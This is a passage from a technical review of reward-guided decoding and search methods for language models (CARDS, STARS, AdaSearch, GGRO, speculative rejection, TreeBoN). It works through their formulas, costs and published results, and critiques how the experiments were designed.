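Here $n$ is the maximum length, $r^*$ is the reward that the finished response should reach, and $r(x)$ is the reward model's score for the prompt alone. The threshold rises because longer texts tend to get higher rewards. Li and colleagues start it above $r(x)$ because they consider the first segments especially important.

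CARDS accepts a segment that brings the text to length $t$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_{\le t}) - \tau_r(t)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

For Llama-7B, the settings were $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.7$, $r^* = 8.5$ and $n = 128$. Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night, and the prompt alone scores 1.5. The threshold then starts at 5.0 and rises to 8.5. The candidates and scores below are invented.

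| First segment | Tokens | Threshold | Reward | Chance of acceptance | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put something in its food to keep it quiet. | 12 | 5.33 | 3.1 | 4% | 0.41 | rejected |
| Talk to your neighbour first, as they may not know. | 14 | 5.38 | 5.1 | 67% | 0.38 | accepted |

The program draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts a candidate if the number is below the acceptance probability. After accepting one, it samples a second segment that continues the advice to talk to the neighbour. If that segment brings the text to 32 tokens, the threshold is 5.88.

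Li and colleagues write that the method ensures rewards no lower than the threshold, but the second candidate passed with a score below it. Only a strict rule, the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, rejects every candidate that scores below the threshold. In their comparison, the strict rule raised the average reward from 8.71 to 9.01 but increased the time per 100 responses from 66 to 106 minutes.

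### Speed and quality

The main experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF. The table gives the results for Llama-7B. ARGS scores each of the 40 most probable next tokens with the reward model.

| Method | Base-model calls per response | Reward-model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses | Average reward | GPT-4 rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | – | – | – | 5.80 | 5.26 |
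| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
| Rejection of whole responses | 2,554 | 20 | 224 | 7.68 | 5.79 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 7.85 | 5.82 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 | 7.89 | 6.05 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 8.30 | 6.28 |

CARDS took about a third as long as best-of-20 and reached a higher reward. Its lead over TreeBoN is less certain. Another experiment with the same CARDS settings gave an average reward of 8.71, so repeated runs can differ as much as the two methods do.

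The speed comparison also favours CARDS because best-of-20 appears to have generated its 20 responses one after another. Best-of-20 took 141 seconds per response, or 55 milliseconds per model call, which is about the same per call as CARDS, at 52 milliseconds. A graphics processor can generate many of the 20 responses at once, whereas CARDS has to judge one segment before it can start the next.

On Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, compared with 7.61 for best-of-20. But the GPT-4 rating rose only from 7.05 to 7.65, compared with 7.45 for best-of-20. Li and colleagues also scored the responses with the reward model from the Llama experiments, which had not guided the search. CARDS scored 6.14 and the base model 6.05. They say that such cross-checks may be uninformative because reward models have slightly different preferences. Still, most of the seven-point gain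 seems to be specific to the reward model that guided the search, as one would expect from over-optimisation.

Safety improved only slightly. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 93% for Llama-7B and from 71% to 63% for Mistral-7B.

The abstract reports "over 90% win-ties", meaning that a judge rated the CARDS response at least as good as the other method's in over 90% of comparisons. CARDS reached that level against only some baselines. Its average across two judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3, was 97.5% against the Llama base model and 82.5% against the Mistral one, but 62% against Llama-7B trained with PPO. Ties count in favour of CARDS, so it would also score 62% against an equally good method if 24% of the comparisons were ties. Li and colleagues claimed 99% win-ties and five times faster text generation in an earlier workshop version.

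### Which parts of CARDS matter

Entropy may not be the best criterion for ending a segment. When Li and colleagues ended each segment at a full stop instead, the average reward on Mistral-7B rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and the GPT-4 rating from 7.66 to 7.80. This required 55% more base-model calls, so the entropy rule's main benefit in this test was speed.

The effect of $\beta$ is harder to explain. Under the formula, a large $\beta$ makes the program accept almost everything, so the search should be fast and its output should resemble the base model's. In the published results for Llama-7B with $r^* = 8.5$, however, $\beta = 2$ gave an average reward of 3.50, far below the base model's 5.80, and took 1,195 calls per response instead of 779 for $\beta = 0.7$. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ is close to the strict rule but gave a lower reward (7.85 against 9.01) and needed more calls. The program that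 produced these results probably differs from the published rule.

### Fixed segments for large batches

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, object to entropy-based segments for two reasons. First, a model can be confidently wrong. It may invent a citation and several sentences of findings without its entropy reaching the threshold, so the reward model checks the text too late. Second, segments of different lengths waste time when a server processes many requests together, because the batch has to wait for its longest segment before the reward model can run.

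The 32-token cap in CARDS limits the damage from confident errors. The batching problem is more serious, and Li and colleagues acknowledge it. Their workaround ends all segments in a batch when the average entropy crosses the threshold. With four responses per batch, this lowered the average reward from 12.17 to 9.74, although the GPT-4 rating fell only from 7.66 to 7.48.

STARS keeps the accept-or-resample test but applies it every 15 or 30 tokens. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, its win-tie rate against the base model was 60.2% with Llama-7B and 64.5% with Mistral-7B, lower than the 64.5% and 69.8% for CARDS. In batches of 64, STARS with 15-token segments produced 185 accepted tokens per second, while CARDS produced 120.5.

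We can learn little about useful searches from this speed test, because neither method improved the responses much. Their win rates were 51.2% and 51.5%, where 50% means no improvement. Ordinary sampling produced 210 tokens per second, so STARS can have rejected at most about 12% of its text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, CARDS discarded about 85% of what Llama-7B generated. The CARDS segments rejected in the speed test averaged 45 tokens, which would be impossible with a 32-token cap.

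### Spending more samples on the opening

Rejection sampling draws more samples for difficult segments, but the total number isn't known in advance. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) describes AdaSearch, which fixes the total and decides beforehand how to divide it among blocks. AdaSearch is blockwise best-of-$K$ with a reward model as the scorer and a search width $K_i$ that varies by block.

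For a response of $B$ blocks and a budget of $T$ samples per block on average, the widths must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} K_i = TB$$

The main schedule decays exponentially, with $K_i = K_1 \gamma^{\,i-1}$ and $\gamma < 1$. With four blocks of 32 tokens, $T = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the widths are 64, 32, 16 and 8. That makes 120 samples, or 3,840 tokens, as many as best-of-30 generates for 128-token responses. A linear schedule uses widths of 42, 34, 26 and 18, a quadratic one uses 60, 36, 16 and 8, and "growth" schedules reverse these orders.

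Quamar and colleagues favour early blocks because the candidates' rewards vary most there, which makes the best of many samples stand out more. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance of the rewards was nearly 46% lower in the second block than in the first, and over 75% lower in the fourth. Part of this drop is expected because candidates for the fourth block share the first 96 tokens and the reward model scores the whole text.

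We can roughly estimate the gain from each schedule by assuming that scores within each block are normally distributed, that the third block's standard deviation lies between those of its neighbours, and that the gains from the four selections add up. The expected total gain, in units of the first block's standard deviation, is then about 5.8 for both equal and linearly decaying widths, 5.6 for exponential decay and 5.1 for exponential growth. Saving samples for the end is clearly worse, but the falling variance does not by itself justify a steep decay, because the 64th sample adds much less than the 8th. Scores are also less reliable early on. Their correlation with the final reward was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three.

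### AdaSearch at equal budget

Quamar and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks and had GPT-4.1 compare each response with one from the same model without search. The win rates in the table are averages over the eight models, and the decay and growth columns each also average over the three schedules.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Growth | Equal widths | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
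| HarmfulQA (harmful questions) | 79.1 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.4 |

Decay beat best-of-30 by 5 to 9 percentage points. Most of this gain came from selecting block by block, since equal widths achieved at least three quarters of it. The uneven allocation added only 1 to 2 points, but did so fairly consistently, in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and task.

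The size of that extra gain is uncertain. The exponential schedule (64, 32, 16, 8) and the quadratic one (60, 36, 16, 8) are almost the same, yet on GSM8K their win rates were 83% and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% and 82% for its DPO-trained version. Moving four samples from the first block to the second can hardly cause such gaps, so something else in the experiments must change the win rates by more than the average benefit of decay. In a separate test of $\gamma$, values between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results, and results were worse when almost all the samples went to the first block.

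The win rates also measure narrower qualities than the task names suggest. For HH-RLHF, the judge was told to consider only harmlessness, so an unhelpful refusal could win. The same limitation applies to the finding that models of about 7 billion parameters with AdaSearch beat Llama-405B on 71% to 85% of these prompts. For GSM8K, the judge was told to prefer correct answers and, when both were correct, longer explanations. With search, three of the weaker models won less than half of their GSM8K comparisons against their own responses without search.

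Quamar and colleagues also varied the number of beams in a blockwise beam search. With four models on HH-RLHF, using more beams early on gave win rates 2 to 5 points higher than using a constant number.

### Adding tokens that the base model would not choose

All these searches depend on the base model to propose a good continuation sooner or later. Gradient-guided reward optimisation (GGRO), which Lin and Zhang proposed in 2026, relaxes this limit by inserting tokens that the reward model favours. Ruqi Zhang is also an author of the CARDS paper, and GGRO uses the same entropy rule to divide the text. For each segment, it does the following:

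1. The base model writes a candidate segment by always taking the most probable token, until the entropy reaches the threshold.
2. The program computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the segment's first token. The gradient estimates how the reward would change if another token stood there.
3. The program puts the most promising token, called a nudging token, at the start of the segment, and the base model writes a new continuation from it.
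4. After up to eight rounds, the program keeps the candidate with the highest reward.

If $g_v$ is the gradient for token $v$, replacing token $u$ with $v$ changes the reward by roughly $g_v - g_u$, so the program should choose the token with the largest $g_v$. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would select the token expected to lower the reward most. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the candidates' rewards rose in the experiments.

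Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with CARDS and with the reward-model version of chunk-level beam search, run with six beams and six successors. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the safety test, each harmful request came with a response that already began "Sure, I can help with that." The times are for 100 prompts.

| Method | Successful attacks (%) | Helpfulness on HH-RLHF (1–10) | ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Minutes, HH-RLHF | Minutes, MMLU-Pro |
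|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 54.0 | 8.03 | 84.0 | 44.1 | – | – |
| Rejection of whole responses | 47.1 | 8.57 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 100 | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 8.67 | 92.8 | 52.5 | 201 | 1,293 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9 | 8.39 | 90.5 | 51.2 | 327 | 1,860 |
| CARDS | 35.6 | 8.41 | 91.8 | 50.3 | 92 | 528 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 8.75 | 94.3 | 54.0 | 252 | 367 |

CARDS and chunk-level beam search produced responses of similar quality, but CARDS was 3.5 times as fast on both timed tasks in the table. CARDS also needed less memory than best-of-64 because it works on one candidate at a time. In the safety test, its memory use peaked at 29 gigabytes, compared with 44 for best-of-64.

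The comparison with whole-response rejection is less favorable. In the original experiments, working by segment cut the time by about two thirds or more and improved the ratings. Here it cut the time by only 7% on HH-RLHF and MMLU-Pro, and CARDS did slightly worse on helpfulness and both reasoning tests and clearly better only on safety. The time saving may be small because a capable base model often writes an acceptable complete response within a few attempts.

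GGRO's main advantage was also on safety. When Lin and Zhang replaced the nudging tokens with ordinary samples, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on the two reasoning tests fell by only one or two points. This fits the method's purpose, because the base model rarely generates a refusal after "Sure, I can help with that", and a search over its samples therefore has few refusals to choose from. On ordinary HH-RLHF prompts, the judge preferred GGRO in 48.7% of comparisons and CARDS in 44.7%, a difference of six prompts out of 150.

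On harmless requests that sound dangerous, GGRO refused 3.6%, CARDS 4.4%, the base model 6.0% and best-of-64 0.4%, so the extra safety did not come from refusing everything.

### Resampling from a larger model

Another way to get better candidates is to have a different model write the replacement. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies this to reasoning problems. A small model drafts each step, a process reward model (one trained to judge intermediate steps) scores it, and a large model rewrites the step if the score is too low. The aim is to save computation by using the large model only for low-scoring steps. The analysis assumes that the large model's steps are, on average, at least as good as the small model's.

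*Arbitrage* (2025) points out that, with the fixed threshold, a low score triggers a call to the large model even if the step is so hard that the large model would do no better. *Arbitrage* instead bases the decision on how much the large model is likely to improve the step. The same objection applies to CARDS, which keeps resampling a low-scoring segment even when the base model is unlikely to produce a better one.

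*From Tokens to Steps* (2026) removes the external reward model and evaluates each step using the language models' own internal signals, which avoids the delay of running another model. This approach suits reasoning, where the aim is a correct answer. Internal confidence is a weaker guide for alignment, because a model can be as confident in a harmful sentence as in a harmless one.

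## Speculative rejection of weak partial responses

CARDS examines one candidate at a time, which leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. Sun and colleagues' speculative rejection starts thousands of responses at once, more than the GPU has memory to finish. Whenever the memory is nearly full, it scores the responses with a reward model, stops the lowest-scoring ones and lets the rest continue. The aim is to do about as well as best-of-n with $n$ in the thousands, but on one GPU instead of dozens. An earlier workshop paper by much of the same team, *Accelerating Best-of-N via Speculative Rejection* (Zhang, Haider and colleagues, 2024), reported substantial speedups from stopping unpromising responses early.

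### A schedule set by memory

As a model generates text, the GPU keeps intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the total number of tokens in all unfinished responses. Best-of-n needs enough memory for all $n$ responses at full length, so most of that memory is empty at the start. Much of the GPU's computing capacity is also idle when there are few responses, because the GPU spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. Generating extra responses early on therefore adds little time.

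Speculative rejection chooses an initial number of responses to suit the GPU's memory and the length of the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Extend all the unfinished responses until the memory is nearly full.
2. Score each response as it stands with the reward model.
3. Stop those that score below a cutoff, and free their memory.

When no unfinished responses remain, it returns the finished one with the highest reward. The cutoff is

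$$r_{\text{cut}} = q_\alpha\left(\left\{ r\big(x, y^{(k)}_{\le \tau_k}\big) : k = 1, \dots, b \right\}\right)$$

where $b$ is the number of responses, $\tau_k$ is the current length of response $k$, and $q_\alpha$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores fall. With a rejection rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, the cutoff is the median. For a response that has already ended, the score is its final reward. CARDS needs a target reward in advance, but this cutoff depends only on how the responses to the same prompt compare with each other. With $\alpha = 0$ and $n$ initial responses, the method is the same as best-of-n.

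The rejection times follow from the memory. If it holds $C$ tokens and $b$ responses are running, it fills up when each response is $C/b$ tokens long. After a rejection, the remaining responses can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$ before it fills up again. Suppose the memory holds 240,000 tokens, every response would be 2,000 tokens long, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Starting with 4,800 responses gives this schedule:

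| Length when memory fills (tokens) | Responses running | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 400 | 600 | 300 |
| 800 | 300 | 150 |
| 1,600 | 150 | 75 |

Speculative rejection then completes the 75 remaining responses. Best-of-n could complete 120 responses in the same memory, but it would have started only those 120.

This schedule does not depend on how informative the scores are. It rejects half of the candidates after 50 tokens, which is a sentence or two, and has rejected 94% after 400. With twice the memory and the same initial number of candidates, the first rejection would come at 100 tokens instead, even with the same prompt and reward model.

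A lower $\alpha$ makes better use of the memory. After the first rejection, the number of responses running at length $t$ is always between $(1-\alpha)C/t$ and $C/t$, so the memory can be half empty with $\alpha = 0.5$ but stays at least 90% full with $\alpha = 0.1$. A lower $\alpha$ also requires more scoring, with about 35 rounds in this example instead of six. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a lower $\alpha$ led to higher rewards but took slightly longer.

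Speculative rejection and AdaSearch both consider many openings and few endings. This makes the contrast between them less sharp than Quamar and colleagues suggest when they describe speculative rejection as a faster way to run a search that spreads its effort evenly, whereas AdaSearch reallocates the effort. A clearer difference is that AdaSearch samples new continuations of the text it keeps, while speculative rejection never adds a candidate, so it cannot recover if all 4,800 responses start badly.

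### How it differs from speculative decoding

Speculative decoding has a similar name but a different purpose. As *SpecDec++* (2024) describes it, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. The program replaces the first rejected token with a sample from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. For example, if the small model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the large model gives it 0.3, the program accepts that token half the time. This procedure gives the output exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written everything.

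Speculative decoding thus produces the same kind of text faster, while speculative rejection, like best-of-n, deliberately shifts the distribution towards high-reward responses. Sun and colleagues note that speculative decoding could generate the candidates for speculative rejection.

### The ideal cutoff

To show how much early stopping could save, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to one prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored each response at token 256 and again when it was complete. The response with the highest final reward had scored 2.92 at token 256. Stopping every response below 2.92 at that point would have kept the best one and, they report, avoided generating about 85.5% of the tokens.

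An algorithm could not use this cutoff in practice, because finding the best response requires finishing all 1,000, which leaves no computation to save. A cutoff from another prompt would not work either, since rewards vary widely between prompts. The algorithm uses a quantile instead, which assumes that the best response is already among the top $1-\alpha$ of the candidates.

The 85.5% figure also looks too high. The program cannot stop a response before token 256, so to save 85.5% of all tokens, the responses that reach that point would have to average about 1,770 tokens or more. That is long for a model that Sun and colleagues describe as giving fairly short answers. The figure may instead be the share of responses stopped. If so, and if the responses averaged 512 tokens, the saving would be about 43%.

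### Matching best-of-n with fewer GPUs

The main experiments used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing instruction following. Speculative rejection ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest best-of-n that fitted on the same GPU was best-of-120, and Sun and colleagues doubled $n$ and the number of GPUs together, up to best-of-3840 for 32 GPUs. They had eight GPUs, so they ran the larger searches in several batches. These GPU counts are for a user who wants an answer in about the same time. One GPU could run best-of-480 in four batches, but it would take four times as long.

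With Llama-3-8B as the base model and RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, speculative rejection reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. This result is the basis for the abstract's claim that the method is "16 to 32 times more computationally efficient". The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses allow fewer rounds of rejection.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses with those from best-of-120. These searches used a different reward model, ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B. The table gives win rates in per cent.

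| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Best-of-1920 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Speculative rejection, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 |
| Best-of-3840, corrected for length | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Speculative rejection, corrected for length | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

Speculative rejection beat best-of-120 with all three models. It also did better than best-of-3840 with Llama-3-8B but worse with Mistral-7B.

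Each result comes from only 100 prompts, and the paper gives no error bars. Sun and colleagues cite the cost of the experiments and argue that the speedup is large enough to be convincing anyway. That is reasonable for the speedup but not for the win rates, which could easily be off by five points. The 6.7-point deficit on Mistral-7B and the 2.1-point lead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct may both be due to chance.

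### Results that a larger pool cannot explain

The lead of 14.4 points on Llama-3-8B is probably not just chance, but the search alone doesn't explain it well. Speculative rejection can never find a higher reward than best-of-n would by completing every response in the same initial pool. Sun and colleagues give 5,000 as an example pool size, which is not much larger than 3,840, and best-of-n had already stopped improving on this model at about 480 samples.

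Length may be part of the explanation. Correcting for length raises speculative rejection's win rate by three to four points on every model, which suggests that its responses were shorter than those of best-of-120. The cutoff may favour short responses because the method ranks finished and unfinished responses together. The best response in the earlier example gained more than five points after token 256, so a response that ends early can push unfinished ones that would have scored higher below the cutoff.

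Over-optimisation could also have limited best-of-n's performance. *Best-of-Tails* reports that on AlpacaFarm, best-of-n's true reward, as measured by a second reward model, rises at first but eventually falls as $n$ grows.

A second experiment is puzzling in a similar way. Sun and colleagues replaced the reward model with the average log-probability of the response's tokens to test whether the method works for other scores. They report the result as perplexity, which is lower for more probable text, and measure speed relative to best-of-3840.

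| Base model | Perplexity, best-of-3840 | Perplexity, speculative rejection | Speed, best-of-120 | Speed, speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.488 | 1.476 | 33.3× | 76.9× |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.288 | 1.299 | 31.9× | 30.6× |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.318 | 1.887 | 29.5× | 12.1× |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-n's perplexity fell by about 0.11 with each doubling of $n$. At that rate, matching speculative rejection's 1.887 would take about four more doublings, to some 60,000 responses. Speculative rejection is likely to have started with far fewer, so the two programs may have generated text under different settings, such as different length limits.

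The speeds are also hard to compare. On Mistral-7B, speculative rejection took less than half as long as best-of-120, even though it started with more responses. Sun and colleagues ran speculative rejection on their own software, which allocates memory in advance, but ran best-of-n with the standard generation function in Hugging Face's transformers library. They acknowledge that part of the unexpected speedup comes from the library's inefficient handling of grouped-query attention, a technique that shrinks the key-value cache.

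The GPU counts also depend on the software. If a better program could fit 240 responses on one GPU, best-of-n would need 8 to 16 GPUs instead of 16 to 32. A fair test would run both methods on the same software. Speculative rejection probably saves a lot of computation, since it stops most responses early, but these experiments don't establish how much.

### Adapting the rejection to the prompt

Sun and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ for every prompt. They expect early scores to predict final ones better for some prompts than for others, so a program could reject more aggressively where the scores are reliable, but they left this for future work. They also suggest replacing the reward model with a value function. They write that their main result establishes that this would give an optimal speedup, but the paper contains no theoretical results that could establish it.

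*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP, the closest later method, which is designed for reasoning problems. STEP starts 64 attempts at a problem. When the memory is full, it stops only the attempt with the lowest score, so it rejects no more than it has to. At the end of each reasoning step, a small network estimates the chance of a correct answer from the base model's internal state. An attempt's score is the average of these estimates over the steps so far, which makes it less sensitive to one bad step. STEP then chooses the answer by a vote among the surviving attempts, weighted by score.

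STEP took 53% to 74% less time on competition mathematics than finishing all 64 attempts and taking a majority vote, and it was slightly more accurate. On shorter logic problems, the saving was as low as 8%, probably because the memory seldom filled up. STEP's scorer was trained on problems with checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to helpfulness or harmlessness.

Rejecting at a fixed length can hurt results. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) generated several candidates for each reasoning step, scored them with a process reward model after 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and completed only the best quarter. The table shows their results on MATH-500 with 64 candidates, with compute as a share of what the search used without early rejection.

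| Rejection after | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy (%) | Llama compute | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy (%) | Qwen compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the complete step | 51.4 | 100% | 58.8 | 100% |
| 32 tokens | 47.2 | 94% | 55.6 | 66% |
| 64 tokens | 51.2 | 91% | 59.3 | 49% |
| 128 tokens | 51.3 | 69% | 66.1 | 36% |

Rejecting after 32 tokens lost three to four points of accuracy and saved the least compute. Cheshmi and colleagues explain that scoring very early lets more weak candidates through, which the model then has to complete. They claim savings of 1.4 to 9 times "without degrading final performance", but their results include clear losses. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, Llama's accuracy with four candidates fell from 37.1% to between 30.8% and 34.6%, depending on the length at rejection. They leave open how to adapt that length.

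*PAC-CF* (2026) varies the number of candidates it discards by dropping a candidate only if its score is behind by more than a threshold calibrated in advance. This is because a gap large enough to rank two candidates may be too small to justify discarding one permanently. For example, if each score can be wrong by up to one point, a candidate that is 1.5 points behind may still be the better one. By contrast, speculative rejection with $\alpha = 0.5$ would stop half of the candidates even if all their scores were within a point of each other.

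But such a rule cannot guarantee that GPU memory becomes free when it is needed. If the scores are too close, some responses have to wait until others finish. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests without pruning, waiting took about 40% of the time.

*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares the candidates briefly, then picks one without a reward model and stops the rest. It keeps the response whose early internal states agree most with those of the others, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier explain in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026). Agreement, like a model's confidence, is a weaker guide for alignment than for reasoning.

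### Adapting the number of responses

Other methods finish every response they start but vary the number by prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each response as a box with a penalty for opening it, and its algorithm opens boxes until a reward exceeds a threshold. If the best response so far beats a share $u$ of the base model's responses, one more sample raises that share by $(1-u)^2/2$ on average. With a penalty of $c$ per sample on the same scale, the algorithm should stop once $u$ reaches $1 - \sqrt{2c}$. For $c = 0.005$, it stops at the first response in the top 10%, which takes ten samples on average. In practice, the distribution of rewards is unknown and has to be estimated from the samples.

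Sampling responses one after another is slow. *AdaBoN* (2025) uses two batches and divides a fixed budget among many prompts according to the rewards in the first batch. Jacobson and colleagues also use at most two batches, but decide for each prompt separately whether the second is worth the wait. If the first batch was slow, they accept a lower reward and stop. They tested this in simulation and say it could be combined with speculative rejection.

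Their method is meant for servers that handle many users' requests at once, where response times vary with the load. Speculative rejection would also behave differently on such a server, because the memory available for one prompt depends on other users' requests. At busy times, it would have to start fewer responses or stop them sooner, so the same prompt could get a worse answer.

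## TreeBoN and branching from the best partial responses

Speculative rejection stops weak responses but never replaces them, so the pool of candidates keeps shrinking. TreeBoN, which Qiu, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the pool at a constant size by branching. Whenever it drops some responses, it samples several new continuations of each one that remains.

### Four layers of 128 candidates

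TreeBoN divides the maximum response length into equal blocks, called layers. With $N$ candidates and $c$ children per response, it works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ openings from the base model, each one block long.
2. Score the openings and keep the best $N/c$.
3. Sample $c$ continuations of each survivor, which gives $N$ candidates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates reach the maximum length, then return the one with the highest reward.

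The default settings are 128 candidates, four layers and four children. For a maximum length of 384 tokens, each block is 96 tokens long:

| Layer | Length at the end of the layer | Candidates | Tokens generated | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 128 openings | 12,288 | 32 |
| 2 | 192 | 32 × 4 = 128 | 12,288 | 32 |
| 3 | 288 | 32 × 4 = 128 | 12,288 | 32 |
| 4 | 384 | 32 × 4 = 128 | 12,288 | 1 |

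The total is 49,152 tokens, the same as for best-of-128 with 384-token responses. This total doesn't depend on the number of layers or children, because every layer generates $N$ blocks. TreeBoN may need less memory, since candidates with the same opening can share its key-value cache. In the last layer, the cache has to hold at most $32 \times 288 + 128 \times 96 = 21{,}504$ tokens, less than half as many as for best-of-128.

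TreeBoN follows the same procedure as chunk-level beam search with 32 beams, four successors per beam and 96-token blocks. Qiu and colleagues call it a segment-wise beam search. It differs in using more candidates, a different pruning score, and an ordinary reward model for the final choice.

The TreeBoN paper also presents two simpler methods as special cases. It describes speculative rejection as a two-layer tree with one child per response and best-of-n as one with $N$ children, but neither description matches the algorithm. With one child, TreeBoN keeps all $N$ openings, which makes it best-of-n. With $N$ children, it keeps a single opening and samples $N$ endings for it.

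A published example uses eight candidates and the question "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?" With four children per response, only two openings survive the first layer, and both say that unicorns are mythical. One of the rejected openings explains why unicorns "were believed to be easily caught". In the second layer, the two highest-scoring candidates both continue the same opening, so no continuation of the other opening survives.

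This can also happen with the default settings. If siblings tend to survive together, all 128 candidates in the last layer could descend from just two of the original openings. The search would then have little variety left if both openings turned out badly.

### A score weighted towards the opening

To prune, TreeBoN uses an implicit reward from a DPO model, because Qiu and colleagues found an ordinary reward model's partial scores unreliable. Chunk-level beam search adds up the log-probability differences with equal weights, but TreeBoN gives earlier tokens more weight:

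$$s_w(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{1}{k} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The first token has a weight of 1, the tenth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01. (The published formula divides by the number of tokens before each token, which is zero for the first one, so the program presumably counts the token itself.)

The weights can change the ranking. Suppose a user asks about reheating rice, and the log-probability differences for two four-token openings are as follows (the numbers are invented):

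| Opening | Differences by token | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, if you | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Rice can be reheated | −0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.21 |

The second opening has the higher plain sum, but the first has the higher weighted sum because its first word scores highly under the DPO model. Qiu and colleagues base the weighting on earlier work showing that the first few tokens can indicate how safe a whole response is.

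The weighting has two drawbacks. First, the argument that the plain sum measures a change in optimal value no longer applies, because intermediate values do not cancel when tokens have different weights. Second, later selections depend heavily on the opening. At the last pruning step of a 384-token response, the first 96 tokens carry over 80% of the total weight and the newest 96 about 6%. Siblings differ only in their newest tokens, so those tokens still decide between them, but a good opening can keep all its descendants in the search even if the later text is weak.

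### Win rates against best-of-n

The base model was an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tested two DPO models as guides, one from the RLHFlow project and one from Salesforce, both trained from this base model. GPT-4 compared TreeBoN's responses with those from best-of-128, which used an ordinary reward model. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (another collection of instructions) and TutorEval, which tests language models as science tutors. The table gives TreeBoN's percentage win rates for four maximum response lengths.

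| Dataset | DPO model | 192 tokens | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Salesforce | 63.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 58.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | RLHFlow | 63.6 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 51.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Salesforce | 63.1 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 57.6 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHFlow | 61.9 | 53.9 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Salesforce | 60.7 | 59.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | 60.9 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 |
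| TutorEval | Salesforce | 65.0 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| TutorEval | RLHFlow | 62.7 | 53.7 | 48.5 | 46.6 |

TreeBoN won clearly with both guides at a limit of 192 tokens, but its advantage shrank as the limit rose. At 768 tokens, its average win rate was 57% with the Salesforce model and just under 50% with the RLHFlow model. The Salesforce win rates fell by four to nine points between 384 and 768 tokens, though Qiu and colleagues call them "steadily high" over that range and conclude that TreeBoN suits more complex responses.

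One possible reason for the decline is that a four-layer tree has longer blocks when the limit is higher. With a limit of 768 tokens, each block is 192 tokens, so a 300-token response goes through only one selection before it ends. The best-of-n baseline may also improve, because more of its responses are complete when the reward model scores them.

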